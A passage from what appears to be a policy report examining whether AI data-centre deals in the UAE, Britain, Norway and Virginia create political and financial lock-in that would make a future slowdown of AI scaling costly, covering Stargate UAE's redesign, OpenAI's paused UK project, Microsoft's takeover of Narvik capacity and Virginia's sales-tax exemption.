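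The revisions would be expensive. Officials were considering building halls underground and keeping the most sensitive data, such as the military's, at sites inside the mountains of the northern and north-eastern emirates. The designers were adding drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. They were probably also adding blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The Straits Times' report doesn't estimate the extra cost or delay, because Reuters couldn't find out how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan.

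G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" in line with the standards for critical infrastructure of this size. OpenAI said that it was making good progress. Two of Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead on its original site, with some added protection, and the later phases to move. G42 could therefore be right about the building work while Reuters is right about the rest of the campus.

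A dispersed design can reduce lock-in by making the project easier to shrink, since a government can cancel one of ten separate sites more easily than it can abandon a tenth of a single campus. A redesign also gives the UAE a chance to scale back without admitting it. But the design could increase lock-in too, because a government would be very reluctant to let treaty inspectors into a data centre that holds military data inside a mountain.

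The war severely tested whether the UAE wanted the project. Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had long marketed themselves as safe havens. The UAE could have used it as an excuse to stop, but instead looked for ways to build with protection from concrete and interceptors. The war is much weaker evidence of what would happen if Washington withheld the chips, because even a government determined to build under missile threat at its own expense can't simply decide to build despite an export ban.

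### Is the first 200 megawatts running?

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE had apparently not come online by mid-November 2026, or at least there seems to have been no public announcement. In December 2025, when more than 5,000 workers were on the site, Al Mubarak said he expected this capacity to be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) was giving the date as before the end of the year. A press release of 17 November, which appears as IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described the capacity as "supposed to be live this year", which suggests it was not yet running.

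If so, the project has missed Al Mubarak's date but not G42's, which Al Kaissi had always put at the end of 2026. A delay of a few months would be unremarkable for a construction project even in peacetime, and Iran had publicly threatened this one.

Some of OpenAI's models already run on chips in the UAE. On 2 November the Abu Dhabi government described a pilot that uses OpenAI's "local inference service", which runs finished models in data centres there. Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, does not identify the data centres. They might include part of Stargate UAE, but a pilot of this size would need only a tiny fraction of 200 megawatts, so it proves little about the cluster.

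Whenever it opens, the first stage will be large by local standards. The UAE's operating data centres have a combined capacity of 476 megawatts, the most in the Gulf, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). The full campus would have more than ten times that capacity. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

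If the UAE government built power stations to supply that much electricity and the campus never filled up, it would have spent the money years too early, but it could still use the electricity for homes, factories and desalination plants. The data halls would be harder to repurpose because their cooling is designed for dense racks of AI chips.

### OpenAI inside the government

While the data centre was unfinished, OpenAI was becoming more involved in how Abu Dhabi is run. Sam Altman met the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, on 2 November 2026, and OpenAI signed four agreements there.

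Under the most unusual agreement, Abu Dhabi is rewriting some of its policies and regulations in a form that AI systems can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot with the food safety authority already covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Under another agreement, with OpenAI and the G42 subsidiary Inception42, Mubadala will use AI to find investments and assess their risks. A third agreement concerns energy, an industry whose economics Altman expects AI to transform.

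The fourth is a five-year contract between OpenAI and Inception42 to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools, and to build products for large organisations. If it runs its full term, the contract will end in late 2031, well beyond the useful life of most models now in service.

Like Estonia's schools, Abu Dhabi's permit office will depend on OpenAI without having much of a stake in scaling. That dependence is limited, because once the regulations are machine-readable, another company's model could presumably use them too. Officials still make the final decisions, so they could also go back to checking applications themselves, though applicants would wait longer.

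Inception42 has more to lose from a slowdown than the permit office does. Its business is to sell new AI products to Emirati customers, and better models would give it more to sell. The contract therefore gives Inception42, a subsidiary of the company building the campus, a commercial interest in continued progress.

### Emirati money in OpenAI

The UAE also has a growing financial interest in frontier developers, mainly through MGX, whose founding partners were Mubadala and G42. MGX already owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*.

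Emirati investors approached OpenAI in September 2026 to propose a new funding round, according to Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*, which draws on reporting by CNBC. By early October they were discussing a $30 billion round, with up to $10 billion from Emirati funds. On 6 November the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported that OpenAI had cut the round by at least a third, to no more than $20 billion (*阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*). An Emirati group that included MGX was still expected to be the largest investor, with several billion dollars, while SoftBank and the American firm Coatue were each discussing investments of hundreds of millions.

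OpenAI received $11 billion that same day, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Some of the money was probably Emirati, but the people who described the payment did not name the investors. Up to $9 billion more could follow.

These sums would probably make OpenAI listen to the UAE, but they would not buy control of the company. Even $10 billion would be less than 1 percent of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value, and it would cover little of the company's commitments for chips and data centres, which reportedly exceed $665 billion. But the money would still matter to OpenAI, which had put off its stock market listing until 2027 at the earliest and had large bills to pay in the meantime.

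MGX's stakes in three rival developers protect it fairly well if any one of them fails or falls behind, but a limit on the whole industry would probably reduce the value of all three at once. A government that had only rented out land to OpenAI could hope to find another tenant, but the UAE has invested in the industry in both Abu Dhabi and America, and a general slowdown would hurt it in both places.

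### How hard would the project be to stop?

One reason to think Stargate UAE has become hard to reverse is who is in charge. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed controls G42 and chairs MGX. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother, and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's council on AI. In a democracy, a company that stood to lose from a slowdown would have to lobby the officials who decided on it, whereas in Abu Dhabi the person who would advise the president on the security risks of AI also runs the companies that would lose money. These beneficiaries hardly seem to need to organise to defend the programme, as they do in Pierson's account of policy feedback.

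But such concentrated power could also make it easier to change course. Sheikh Tahnoon doesn't need to win a vote or persuade a union. If he came to believe that advanced AI threatened the UAE, or if Washington offered him something better, he could presumably stop the project faster than Virginia could repeal a tax break. Few Emiratis would lose their jobs, because migrants do most of the country's construction work and a finished data centre employs few people. The UAE hopes to become a hub for AI jobs, but most of those jobs would be in companies that use the computing power, and many could survive on existing models.

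The project is also part of the UAE's plans for life after oil. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have invested heavily in technology and present themselves as reliable suppliers of the land and energy that AI developers need. Abandoning the project would damage that reputation well beyond AI. A limit on the UAE alone would be especially unwelcome because the two countries are rivals, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, plans more than 6 gigawatts of its own.

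All of this shows that the Emirati leadership wants the project badly, but it is weaker evidence that they could keep it going. The first 200 megawatts is only 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts, and even that may not be running yet. Nobody has publicly committed to renting most of the remainder. G42 can keep building, but without American licences its expensive data halls would sit empty.

The entrenchment is therefore uneven. Abu Dhabi would be hard to persuade to shut down a working cluster, but Washington could, in practice, fairly easily prevent the other 4 gigawatts from opening. Abu Dhabi will gain leverage as the chips arrive, although Washington will regain some whenever a generation of chips becomes obsolete and G42 has to ask for the next.

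### Who would pay if Washington stopped the chips?

The UAE would bear most of the financial loss. It would have paid for land, buildings and power for a campus it couldn't fill, and given up its Chinese partners for technology that was no longer coming. OpenAI would lose capacity it had counted on, Nvidia would lose sales, and Oracle would lose part of its business in the region. All of them could lobby Washington directly, and they already have plenty of influence there.

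The diplomatic damage would fall mainly on the United States, because it would be the one breaking the bargain. The UAE cut its AI ties with China in exchange for chips. If the United States stopped the chips, the UAE would have little reason to keep its side and might invite Chinese companies back. China may not have many advanced chips to spare, so the threat may be weaker than it sounds. American officials would still have to take it seriously, since keeping China out was one of their main reasons for making the deal.

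The UAE could also slow its investments in America. Its $1.4 trillion pledge is so large and loosely defined that Abu Dhabi could fall behind on it without announcing the change. If the promised American jobs didn't appear, members of Congress whose districts had expected them would complain to the White House rather than to Abu Dhabi. This is the clearest example so far of Leicht's argument that foreign governments could defend OpenAI in Washington. A country with shares in the company, money in American sites and direct access to the president would be a far more effective advocate than one whose teachers use ChatGPT.

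It is less clear how the war has changed this. The UAE could complain that it was attacked for hosting American forces, after air strikes that the United States helped to carry out. Withholding chips from it so soon afterwards would look ungrateful, and other allies would notice. But the Emiratis also saw during the war how much they need American protection, including the interceptors that might one day defend the data centres. If the United States withheld chips, they would probably complain in private and seek compensation rather than ask American troops to leave.

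The damage to the alliance would depend largely on why Washington stopped the chips. If G42 had let a Chinese company use them, the United States could point to the terms that the UAE had accepted, and few other governments would object. Slowing AI only abroad while American data centres kept growing would do the most damage, because it would confirm the suspicion that the United States had never meant to share. If Washington limited its own developers too, the UAE would lose just as much money but would have less reason to feel cheated. An agreement that included China would do even less damage. The UAE would have no other supplier to turn to, and the promise it made about China in 2025 would matter less to both sides.

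It would also be easier for Washington to act early. As long as it licenses chips in batches, it can reduce the next batch, offer something in return and blame the delay on security reviews, much as it did in 2025. Acting would be harder once the UAE had hundreds of thousands of chips in buildings near an American air base, and government offices, schools and perhaps the Emirati armed forces relied on them.

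## Stargate UK and Stargate Norway: what happened when OpenAI withdrew

In April 2026 OpenAI stepped back from two European data-centre projects. It paused Stargate UK on 9 April, and on 14 April Microsoft took capacity in Norway originally meant for OpenAI. No government had ordered either change, so the two cases are a fairly direct test of what a frontier developer loses by leaving a national partnership and what happens to the computing capacity afterwards.

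### What Britain expected

OpenAI and the British government signed a memorandum of understanding in July 2025. They would explore the use of AI in public services and work on sovereign AI and security research, and OpenAI would add to its British staff of about 100. According to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, OpenAI was careful to call these commitments non-binding.

The data-centre plan followed in September, when OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) announced a partnership with Nvidia and Nscale, a British firm that builds data centres and rents out the chips inside them. OpenAI said it would "explore" using up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and might later use 31,000. The chips would run OpenAI's models for customers who need their computing to stay under British jurisdiction, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. The only site OpenAI named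 was Cobalt Park, near Newcastle.

This was a small project. At the rate of about 510 chips per megawatt used above for Stargate UAE, 8,000 chips would need about 16 megawatts and 31,000 would need about 60, not counting cooling. Even 31,000 chips would be only about 6 percent of what the 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi could hold.

The political promises were much bigger. Ministers announced Stargate UK around President Trump's state visit, as part of a £31 billion technology package. Most of that seems to have been Microsoft's pledge of $30 billion (£22.3 billion). When OpenAI paused, Chandler (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Stargate Pause Puts 5,000 UK Jobs, AI Growth Plans at Risk* that 5,000 jobs were at risk, but that figure had little to do with OpenAI. According to the North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, the 5,000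 jobs are a long-term possibility that depends on a different project at Blyth. The American investment firm Blackstone had committed £10 billion to a data-centre site there, and future partners might add £20 billion. The authority described Stargate UK as separate.

Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to ask where even the £20 billion figure came from. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports the technology department's reply that it was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised on the group's report, adds that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government declared the area an "AI growth zone", where it promises developers faster planning decisions. A minister who wanted to slow AI down would still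 have to answer for the headline figures, because those are what people in the region heard.

### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI said it would go ahead with Stargate UK when regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment, but gave no date. Both concerns had some basis. According to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs*, the war with Iran was pushing up energy prices, and the International Monetary Fund had named Britain as particularly exposed because it relies on gas. The argument over regulation was mostly about copyright. The government had planned to let AI developers train on copyrighted works, but musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa led a backlash. In late March the government adopted a temporary position that barred open access to such works, and OpenAI announced its pause about two weeks later.

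Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the technology department, was unconvinced. He said in a written answer of 21 April (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Zones*, 2026) that neither energy pricing nor regulation had changed since the government announced the north-eastern zone. This seems fair as a statement about policy, but it leaves out the rise in wholesale prices. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable" because OpenAI would face similar copyright problems elsewhere in Europe. He suspected that energy costs, wider economic risks and overstretched investment plans mattered more.

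OpenAI had its own reasons to spend less. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported the pause alongside the company's attempt to rein in spending before a stock market listing. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* connected it to a wider change of strategy, in which OpenAI had also closed its video app and decided not to expand its main Stargate site in Texas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*, OpenAI's infrastructure plans had shrunk from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion to be spent by 2030, although the two figures may not cover the same period. A company making cuts on that scale would first consider cutting projects that were expensive to run and had barely begun.

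Cobalt Park, a Stargate UK site, had about 35 megawatts of existing data-centre capacity, but in April Computer Weekly found no planning applications for more and no construction under way. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, adds that an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where a supercomputer was supposed to go. OpenAI may have sincerely planned to build Stargate UK, but it had invested very little that it could lose by withdrawing.

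### What leaving cost OpenAI

OpenAI does not appear to have paid Britain anything. It kept the memorandum, promised to keep bringing its models into public services, and said it was still hiring in London, its largest research hub outside the United States. The technology department said it was still working with the company. When asked how he would prevent further withdrawals, Narayan answered on 28 April that investment decisions "are a matter for private companies", according to another exchange on Parallel Parliament.

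The government also played down the loss. Narayan said that the owners of Cobalt Park were talking to several other possible customers, and that the growth-zone programme, with five zones and a potential £28 billion of investment, did not depend on any single company. When an MP asked on 21 April whether Nscale would still invest in the north-east, he replied that talks with individual companies were commercially sensitive (Parallel Parliament). A government that says a departure hardly matters weakens its case for compensation, even if it has a contract.

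Regional leaders took the same position. "Our direction has not changed," a spokesperson for the combined authority said in Prolific North's *There is still a strong plan for the AI Growth Zone*. A month later the zone's taskforce announced training in AI and digital skills for tens of thousands of young people and workers (Serle, 2026, *North East AI drive to boost local skills and business growth opportunities*). The training could go ahead without a data centre, so the region could point to progress on its growth zone while Cobalt Park still needed a tenant.

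Much of the political blame fell on the government. Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, said that companies were walking away because Labour had courted big technology firms for headlines and neglected the conditions that attract investment. According to Semafor, an opposition lawmaker said the pause should be a "wake-up call" for ministers. This matters for political lock-in because a British government that deliberately slowed AI would face the same criticism, with more justification, since ministers could not describe their own moratorium as a company's commercial decision, as they could with OpenAI's pause in April.

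The attack was survivable, though. The north-east had suffered a worse disappointment in January 2023, when Britishvolt, a start-up that planned a huge battery factory near Blyth, collapsed. Corner (2026) recalls in *Is Blyth's data centre another false dawn?* that the company had promised 3,000 jobs and that about 250 people lost theirs. Boris Johnson had praised Britishvolt as part of a green industrial revolution, yet the government of the day declined to rescue it. OpenAI paused a project that had hardly started, and failing to create promised jobs angers fewer people than cutting existing ones.

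OpenAI's reputation may have suffered, since the Guardian's reporting made the original announcement look careless. Other governments may trust it less now, but some have still signed agreements with it. Malta announced its ChatGPT subscriptions in May and Chile signed its memorandum in November. But neither country was offering land or power for a data centre, so they had little reason to worry about OpenAI leaving one half-built. A better test of trust would be whether the next government to offer a site insists on a signed lease first.

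### Norway: Microsoft instead of OpenAI

The Norwegian project was larger and more advanced. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a data centre in Narvik, a town inside the Arctic Circle with cheap hydropower. Nscale would design and build it and own it jointly with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. The site would start with 230 megawatts, might add 290 more, and would hold 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI welcomed the chance to be "an initial offtaker with the option to scale", meaning an early customer that could buy more capacity later. Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority access to some of the capacity.

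Norway's government had only a small role in Stargate Norway. Although the project was part of OpenAI for Countries, the main commitments were between companies. OpenAI said it would talk to officials about adopting AI and about the country's goals for sovereign AI, but it announced no agreement with them.

OpenAI never made one of those commitments itself. It discussed renting capacity from Nscale but did not reach an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft, one of OpenAI's backers, did sign an agreement. It had already committed $6.2 billion at the site, and in 2025 Nscale said that Microsoft would get about 52,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips there. These would need about 100 of the planned 230 megawatts. Narvik therefore had a large customer well before OpenAI withdrew.

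In April 2026 Microsoft ordered more chips for the Narvik site. Nscale (2026) announced that it would supply over 30,000 of Nvidia's newer, more advanced Rubin chips there in 2027. If both orders stand, Microsoft will have more than 80,000 chips at a site with an original target of 100,000.

OpenAI disputed that it had left. IT Pro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get computing there through Microsoft. OpenAI could therefore end up running its models in the same building, on capacity rented from Microsoft. The main change would be that OpenAI no longer risked paying for capacity it didn't need. On that reading, the Norwegian withdrawal barely slowed even OpenAI.

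Work in Narvik has continued. In September the Norwegian builder Hent, which already had a contract for a 25-megawatt building, signed a contract for two more with a combined 75 megawatts. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reports that construction has begun and should finish in 2027. Fenstad still calls OpenAI the customer, which is either out of date or a loose description of its plan to rent through Microsoft. On this schedule, Nscale will miss its original target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, but the delay seems to have little to do with OpenAI, since construction takes time regardless of the tenant.

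In March, Aker exchanged its half of the joint venture for shares in Nscale and became Nscale's largest shareholder. Aker's interest had mainly been in one Norwegian data centre, but it now also stands to lose if Nscale's projects in Britain or the United States fail. A slowdown imposed by the US government could therefore give Aker, one of Norway's best-known companies, a reason to complain to the Norwegian government, even if the rules didn't affect the Narvik data centre.

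### Why another customer was available

Microsoft could replace OpenAI so quickly because large AI companies were competing for sites. In March 2026, for example, Microsoft signed a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts at Nscale's West Virginia campus, enough for about 430,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026). By August Anthropic had taken the first building instead, and it will pay $45 billion to use 460 megawatts. Google and Microsoft had also been negotiating for capacity on the campus, according to Capelouto's *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (2026).

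In a market like this, a developer that gives up a site mostly changes who uses it. If Narvik had stayed empty, the 30,000 Rubin chips would probably have gone to another data centre. This makes it less likely that a cautious developer could slow AI by building less on its own, since its rivals might get the sites and the chips a little sooner.

The evidence for substitution in Britain is weaker than early reports suggested. IT Pro and The Decoder reported that Google would take over the London capacity OpenAI had given up. But Google's chips will be at an Nscale facility in west London. Oladimeji (2026), in *Google Secures Capacity at Nscale Facility in West London*, says this facility is separate from the sites Nscale had been expected to lease to OpenAI, so Google was adding demand elsewhere. The Cobalt Park talks that Narayan mentioned in April do not seem to have led to an announced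 tenant by late November.

Microsoft then withdrew from a separate British project, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reported in October. It had agreed in 2025 to lease capacity from Nscale at Loughton, north-east of London, where a 50-megawatt data centre was to hold about 23,000 chips from early 2027. Seglsten's *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to a long delay in getting electricity to the site. A few weeks earlier, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) had warned about the power supply for what was probably the same project, since Nscale had described Loughton in similar terms.

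Microsoft's commitment to Loughton was harder to leave than OpenAI's to Stargate UK, because Microsoft had agreed to a lease and OpenAI had only agreed to explore one. Microsoft still left when the power was late, perhaps because the lease allowed it or because Nscale did not want a dispute with its most important customer. It is much easier to find a new tenant for a site like Narvik, which has cheap power and builders already at work, than for one that may wait years for a grid connection.

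Demand from the biggest customers has limits even where power is less of a problem. In November the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had also turned down an option to more than double its contract at an Nscale data centre in Texas. Seglsten values the option at tens of billions of dollars. The refusal shows how much Nscale depends on a handful of customers, each of which can make a decision worth more than most of its other contracts. Microsoft may have found better terms elsewhere, so the refusal doesn't show that the market was weakening.

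### What if every developer slowed at once?

If a treaty or an American law stopped the whole industry from adding computing power, the most likely replacements for OpenAI, which are Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, could not take over its sites. In Narvik, Hent might be finishing buildings that Nscale had no chips for. Nscale's shareholders, including Aker, would bear much of the loss, along with lenders and local suppliers who had expected further work.

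Norway as a country would lose less. It could sell the hydropower to other industries or to households, and a data centre that has not opened does not yet support many permanent jobs. A new owner can also find another use for a site. In Blyth, receivers sold the Britishvolt land to Blackstone in 2024, the year after the battery company failed. But Blackstone wanted it for a data centre, and demand for data centres would collapse in a general slowdown. A buyer from another industry might take longer to appear and pay much less.

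A rule that capped only the training of new models would affect the Narvik site less. Microsoft said it wanted the site to supply its customers with AI computing as demand grew across Europe, and much of that computing is used to run finished models. Microsoft might even need the site more if developers could no longer meet demand by releasing new models that did the same work with less computing.

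If a legal cap stopped Microsoft from installing the chips, someone would have to decide whether the signed contracts still required Microsoft to pay for them and Nscale to supply them. Nscale's announcement doesn't address this. Microsoft would have a strong reason to oppose the cap if it still had to pay. Otherwise, Nscale and its lenders would have that reason. No such dispute arose in April because nobody could have enforced OpenAI's loose promises in Britain and Norway.

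What happened in April 2026 is therefore good evidence that a developer can leave a project cheaply before signing for capacity, but poor evidence about stopping one that is half-built under contract, as Narvik was by late 2026. A government halting Narvik in April 2026 would have interrupted a plan and one large customer's order, whereas a year later it would be interrupting the construction of 100 megawatts of capacity, and possibly a working data centre.

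### When leaving becomes a threat

A developer that loses little by leaving can also threaten to leave. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI's pause might be partly an attempt to get clearer government support. He thought rising costs and OpenAI's coming stock market listing mattered too. The circumstances are consistent with an attempt to gain support, since the government had just disappointed AI developers over copyright and OpenAI left itself room to return if conditions improved.

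The threat would be credible because OpenAI had not yet made the kind of fixed investment in Britain that, in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, weakens a company's negotiating position. It could reopen the negotiation months after the announcement with almost as much leverage as before, while ministers who had publicly celebrated the project had more to lose from its failure than at the start. The memorandum and the launch seem to have tied the government's reputation to the plan more than they committed OpenAI to it.

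If OpenAI withdrew as a bargaining tactic, it has won no obvious concession. Ministers repeated that they wanted to create the right conditions for investment, but Narayan, answering questions in April, announced no cheaper electricity for OpenAI and no retreat on copyright. The government may have offered something in private. OpenAI may also have been unwilling to return on any terms Britain could afford, since cheaper electricity would not have solved its wider problem of paying for so much infrastructure at once.

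Britain had already made many of its concessions before OpenAI left. In July, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, put to Narayan a complaint from Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, that the growth zones gave American companies cut-price electricity. Narayan replied that the government had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment with very little public money, mainly by speeding up permits and planning. He called the zones "foundational" to British sovereignty over AI (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). If he is right about how the zones work, Britain loosened its rules to compete for data centres in general, without any single company having to threaten it.

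Regulation does not necessarily drive investors away. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, wanted Britain to pass a broad AI law because companies dislike uncertainty, and he blamed the government for putting off a decision on copyright. A developer planning a data centre that will run for decades might prefer a strict, settled rule to a lenient one that could change. But this argument works better for copyright or planning than for a limit on scaling, because knowing when a cap on computing power would take effect wouldn't make a new data centre more profitable.

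Narvik's council shows that a host can add conditions without losing the project. Councillors backed a study of cooling the data centre with seawater. They also required Nscale to document how the warmer water would affect marine life, and to replace a woodland used for play and outdoor recreation if construction damaged it, according to Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*. These demands are modest, and a company with a large customer waiting would be unlikely to abandon Narvik over them. Making the same demands would have been riskier if the site had just lost its only tenant.

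The British government has remained keen on data centres despite OpenAI's pause and Microsoft's departure from Loughton. At the July hearing, Byrne said that Washington had recently delayed British access to some advanced models, and that the new prime minister's team reportedly worried about relying so heavily on the United States. Narayan proposed securing more chips first, then diversifying suppliers, then building up British technology in a few areas. He said he had negotiated for 100,000 chips to come to Britain. Fear of depending on American AI was leading the government to seek more computing capacity, much of which would come from American companies.

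In November the growth minister said that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure", according to *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026). The obstacle is now electricity more than political will. *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a substation in north-east England that should open by the end of 2029 with a capacity of 1,440 megavolt-amperes, enough for well over a gigawatt of demand. If the substation goes ahead, it will be a much larger commitment to data centres in the region than OpenAI ever made, and it will need customers even if OpenAI isn't one of them.

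## Virginia: a tax break that survived an attempt to repeal it

Part of Virginia's government tried to back out of its deal, whereas in Britain and Norway the developer backed out. In 2026 the state Senate voted to end a tax break that saves data-centre operators well over $1 billion a year, and the dispute held up the state budget for three months. The tax break survived, but operators now also pay a new tax on electricity.

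Virginia has more data centres than any other state or any foreign country, so it is a good place to look for lock-in. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the legislature's audit commission, reports that these buildings handle websites, email, video streaming and financial transactions as well as AI. But operators buy AI servers under the same tax break, and a limit on new data centres would affect every use.

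### The exemption and the Amazon deal

Virginia's sales tax ranges from 5.3 to 7 percent, depending on locality. Data-centre operators pay none of it on servers, network equipment, cooling systems or backup generators if they invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the local average wage. In poorer areas, about half that investment and 10 jobs are enough. An operator needs only one agreement per locality, according to WTVR (2026), a Richmond television station, so a company with several campuses in one county can qualify with 50 jobs in total. The exemption also covers replacement equipment, and operators typically replace their servers about every five years.

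The legislature created the exemption in 2008 for a few areas and extended it statewide in 2010. Lawmakers initially expected to give up about $1.5 million in revenue, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Tax Exemption Changes Still Holding Up Virginia Budget* (2026). To qualify, an operator must sign a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), a state agency. For most operators, the exemption ends in mid-2035.

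The largest investors can keep the tax exemption for longer because of a deal that Glenn Youngkin, then governor, made with Amazon Web Services. Amazon promised to invest at least $35 billion in Virginia data centres. In 2023 the legislature wrote the arrangement into a law that other companies can also use. An operator that invests $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs keeps the exemption until 2040, and one that invests $100 billion and creates 2,500 jobs keeps it until 2050. The Senate passed the law by 36 votes to 4, according to SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers*. Those who voted for it included Louise Lucas, the Democrat who later led the campaign for repeal, and Richard Stuart, a Republican who now calls it "probably the worst vote I ever made".

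The ordinary exemption makes every server cheaper, but the extension also rewards a company for reaching an investment threshold. An operator that had already invested $90 billion could get ten more years of tax-free servers by spending another $10 billion, so it would have a reason to keep building in Virginia even if demand weakened a little.

### What the state gives up

Operators reported saving $1.94 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, up from $929 million two years earlier, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Nobody independently checked the companies' figures. Much of the public debate used a lower figure for 2025, about $1.6 billion, which probably leaves out localities' share of the tax.

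The state recovers some of this money because construction workers and technicians pay taxes and spend their wages. In 2024 JLARC estimated that it recovers 48 cents of revenue for every dollar forgone, slightly more than the 41 cents for Virginia's average business incentive. At the 48-cent rate, the net cost in fiscal 2025 would have been 52 percent of $1.6 billion, or about $0.83 billion.

The return seems to have fallen since then. *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (Potomac Local News, 2026) reports that JLARC's staff put it at only 22 cents per dollar in November 2026. That makes the net cost about $1.25 billion, 50% more than at the earlier rate. JLARC's earlier study gives one possible reason, which is that most of the benefit to Virginia comes from construction, while most of the cost comes from servers, which operators buy from outside the state and keep replacing.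 But spending on buildings also rose quickly in fiscal 2025, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The results depend heavily on how much investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. JLARC has usually assumed 90 percent. In support, it points out that the companies call the exemption a key consideration, though they have a reason to say so. It also notes that California and New Jersey, which offer no exemption, have fairly small data-centre markets given their locations. JLARC concedes that nobody can measure the effect precisely. Its economic model also omits some possible costs, such as the harm to health from power stations' emissions.

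The Department of Taxation's report is much more favourable because it also counts local taxes. It estimates that investments from fiscal 2024 and 2025 will produce $5.3 billion in state and local revenue over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in forgone tax. About two-thirds of that revenue goes to localities, although the state bears most of the cost. In Loudoun County, which has about half of Virginia's data-centre industry, data centres supplied 31 percent of local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, and the county has used the money to lower its property tax rates. Loudoun therefore has far more to lose from a slowdown than the state treasury does.

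Even the favourable result is sensitive to the department's assumption that 90 percent of the investment would not come without the exemption. With the exemption, Virginia and its localities come out $2.1 billion ahead over the five years. Without it, they would collect both the $5.3 billion and the $3.2 billion, a total of $8.5 billion, if all the investment still came, and proportionally less if only some did. If a quarter came, they would collect about $2.1 billion and break even. If more than a quarter came, repeal would leave them better off.

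### Few permanent jobs, many builders

In fiscal 2025, the operators that claimed the exemption had 9,395 direct jobs in Virginia, including 1,610 new ones. They saved about $207,000 in tax per direct job that year, while the average salary in the new jobs was nearly $120,000. This comparison slightly understates the exemption's benefits because it leaves out the jobs the exemption supports in construction and at suppliers.

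Most of the jobs come from construction. According to JLARC, a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers once it opens, half of them contractors, but needs about 1,500 at the height of construction. JLARC estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs a year across the Virginia economy between fiscal 2021 and 2023, of which 59,000 came from the construction phase.

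A data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, so construction workers depend on a steady supply of new projects. JLARC noted that the industry would have to keep growing just to maintain its current benefit to the economy. This dependence on new construction matters more for a slowdown than the size of the tax break. If the government stopped new construction but let existing data centres keep running, their technicians would keep their jobs, but thousands of electricians and pipefitters would need other work.

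An electricians' union in northern Virginia told JLARC that its apprenticeship courses had grown from 300 people to 500 in a few years. During the 2026 budget dispute, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers sent members to Richmond to defend the exemption. Axios' *Why Virginia still doesn't have a budget* reports that the data-centre boom had let them earn more and work closer to home. Leicht thought OpenAI employed too few people to have a carmaker's political influence, but in Virginia the building trades gave the industry some of the influence that its own small workforce could not.

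### The budget fight of 2026

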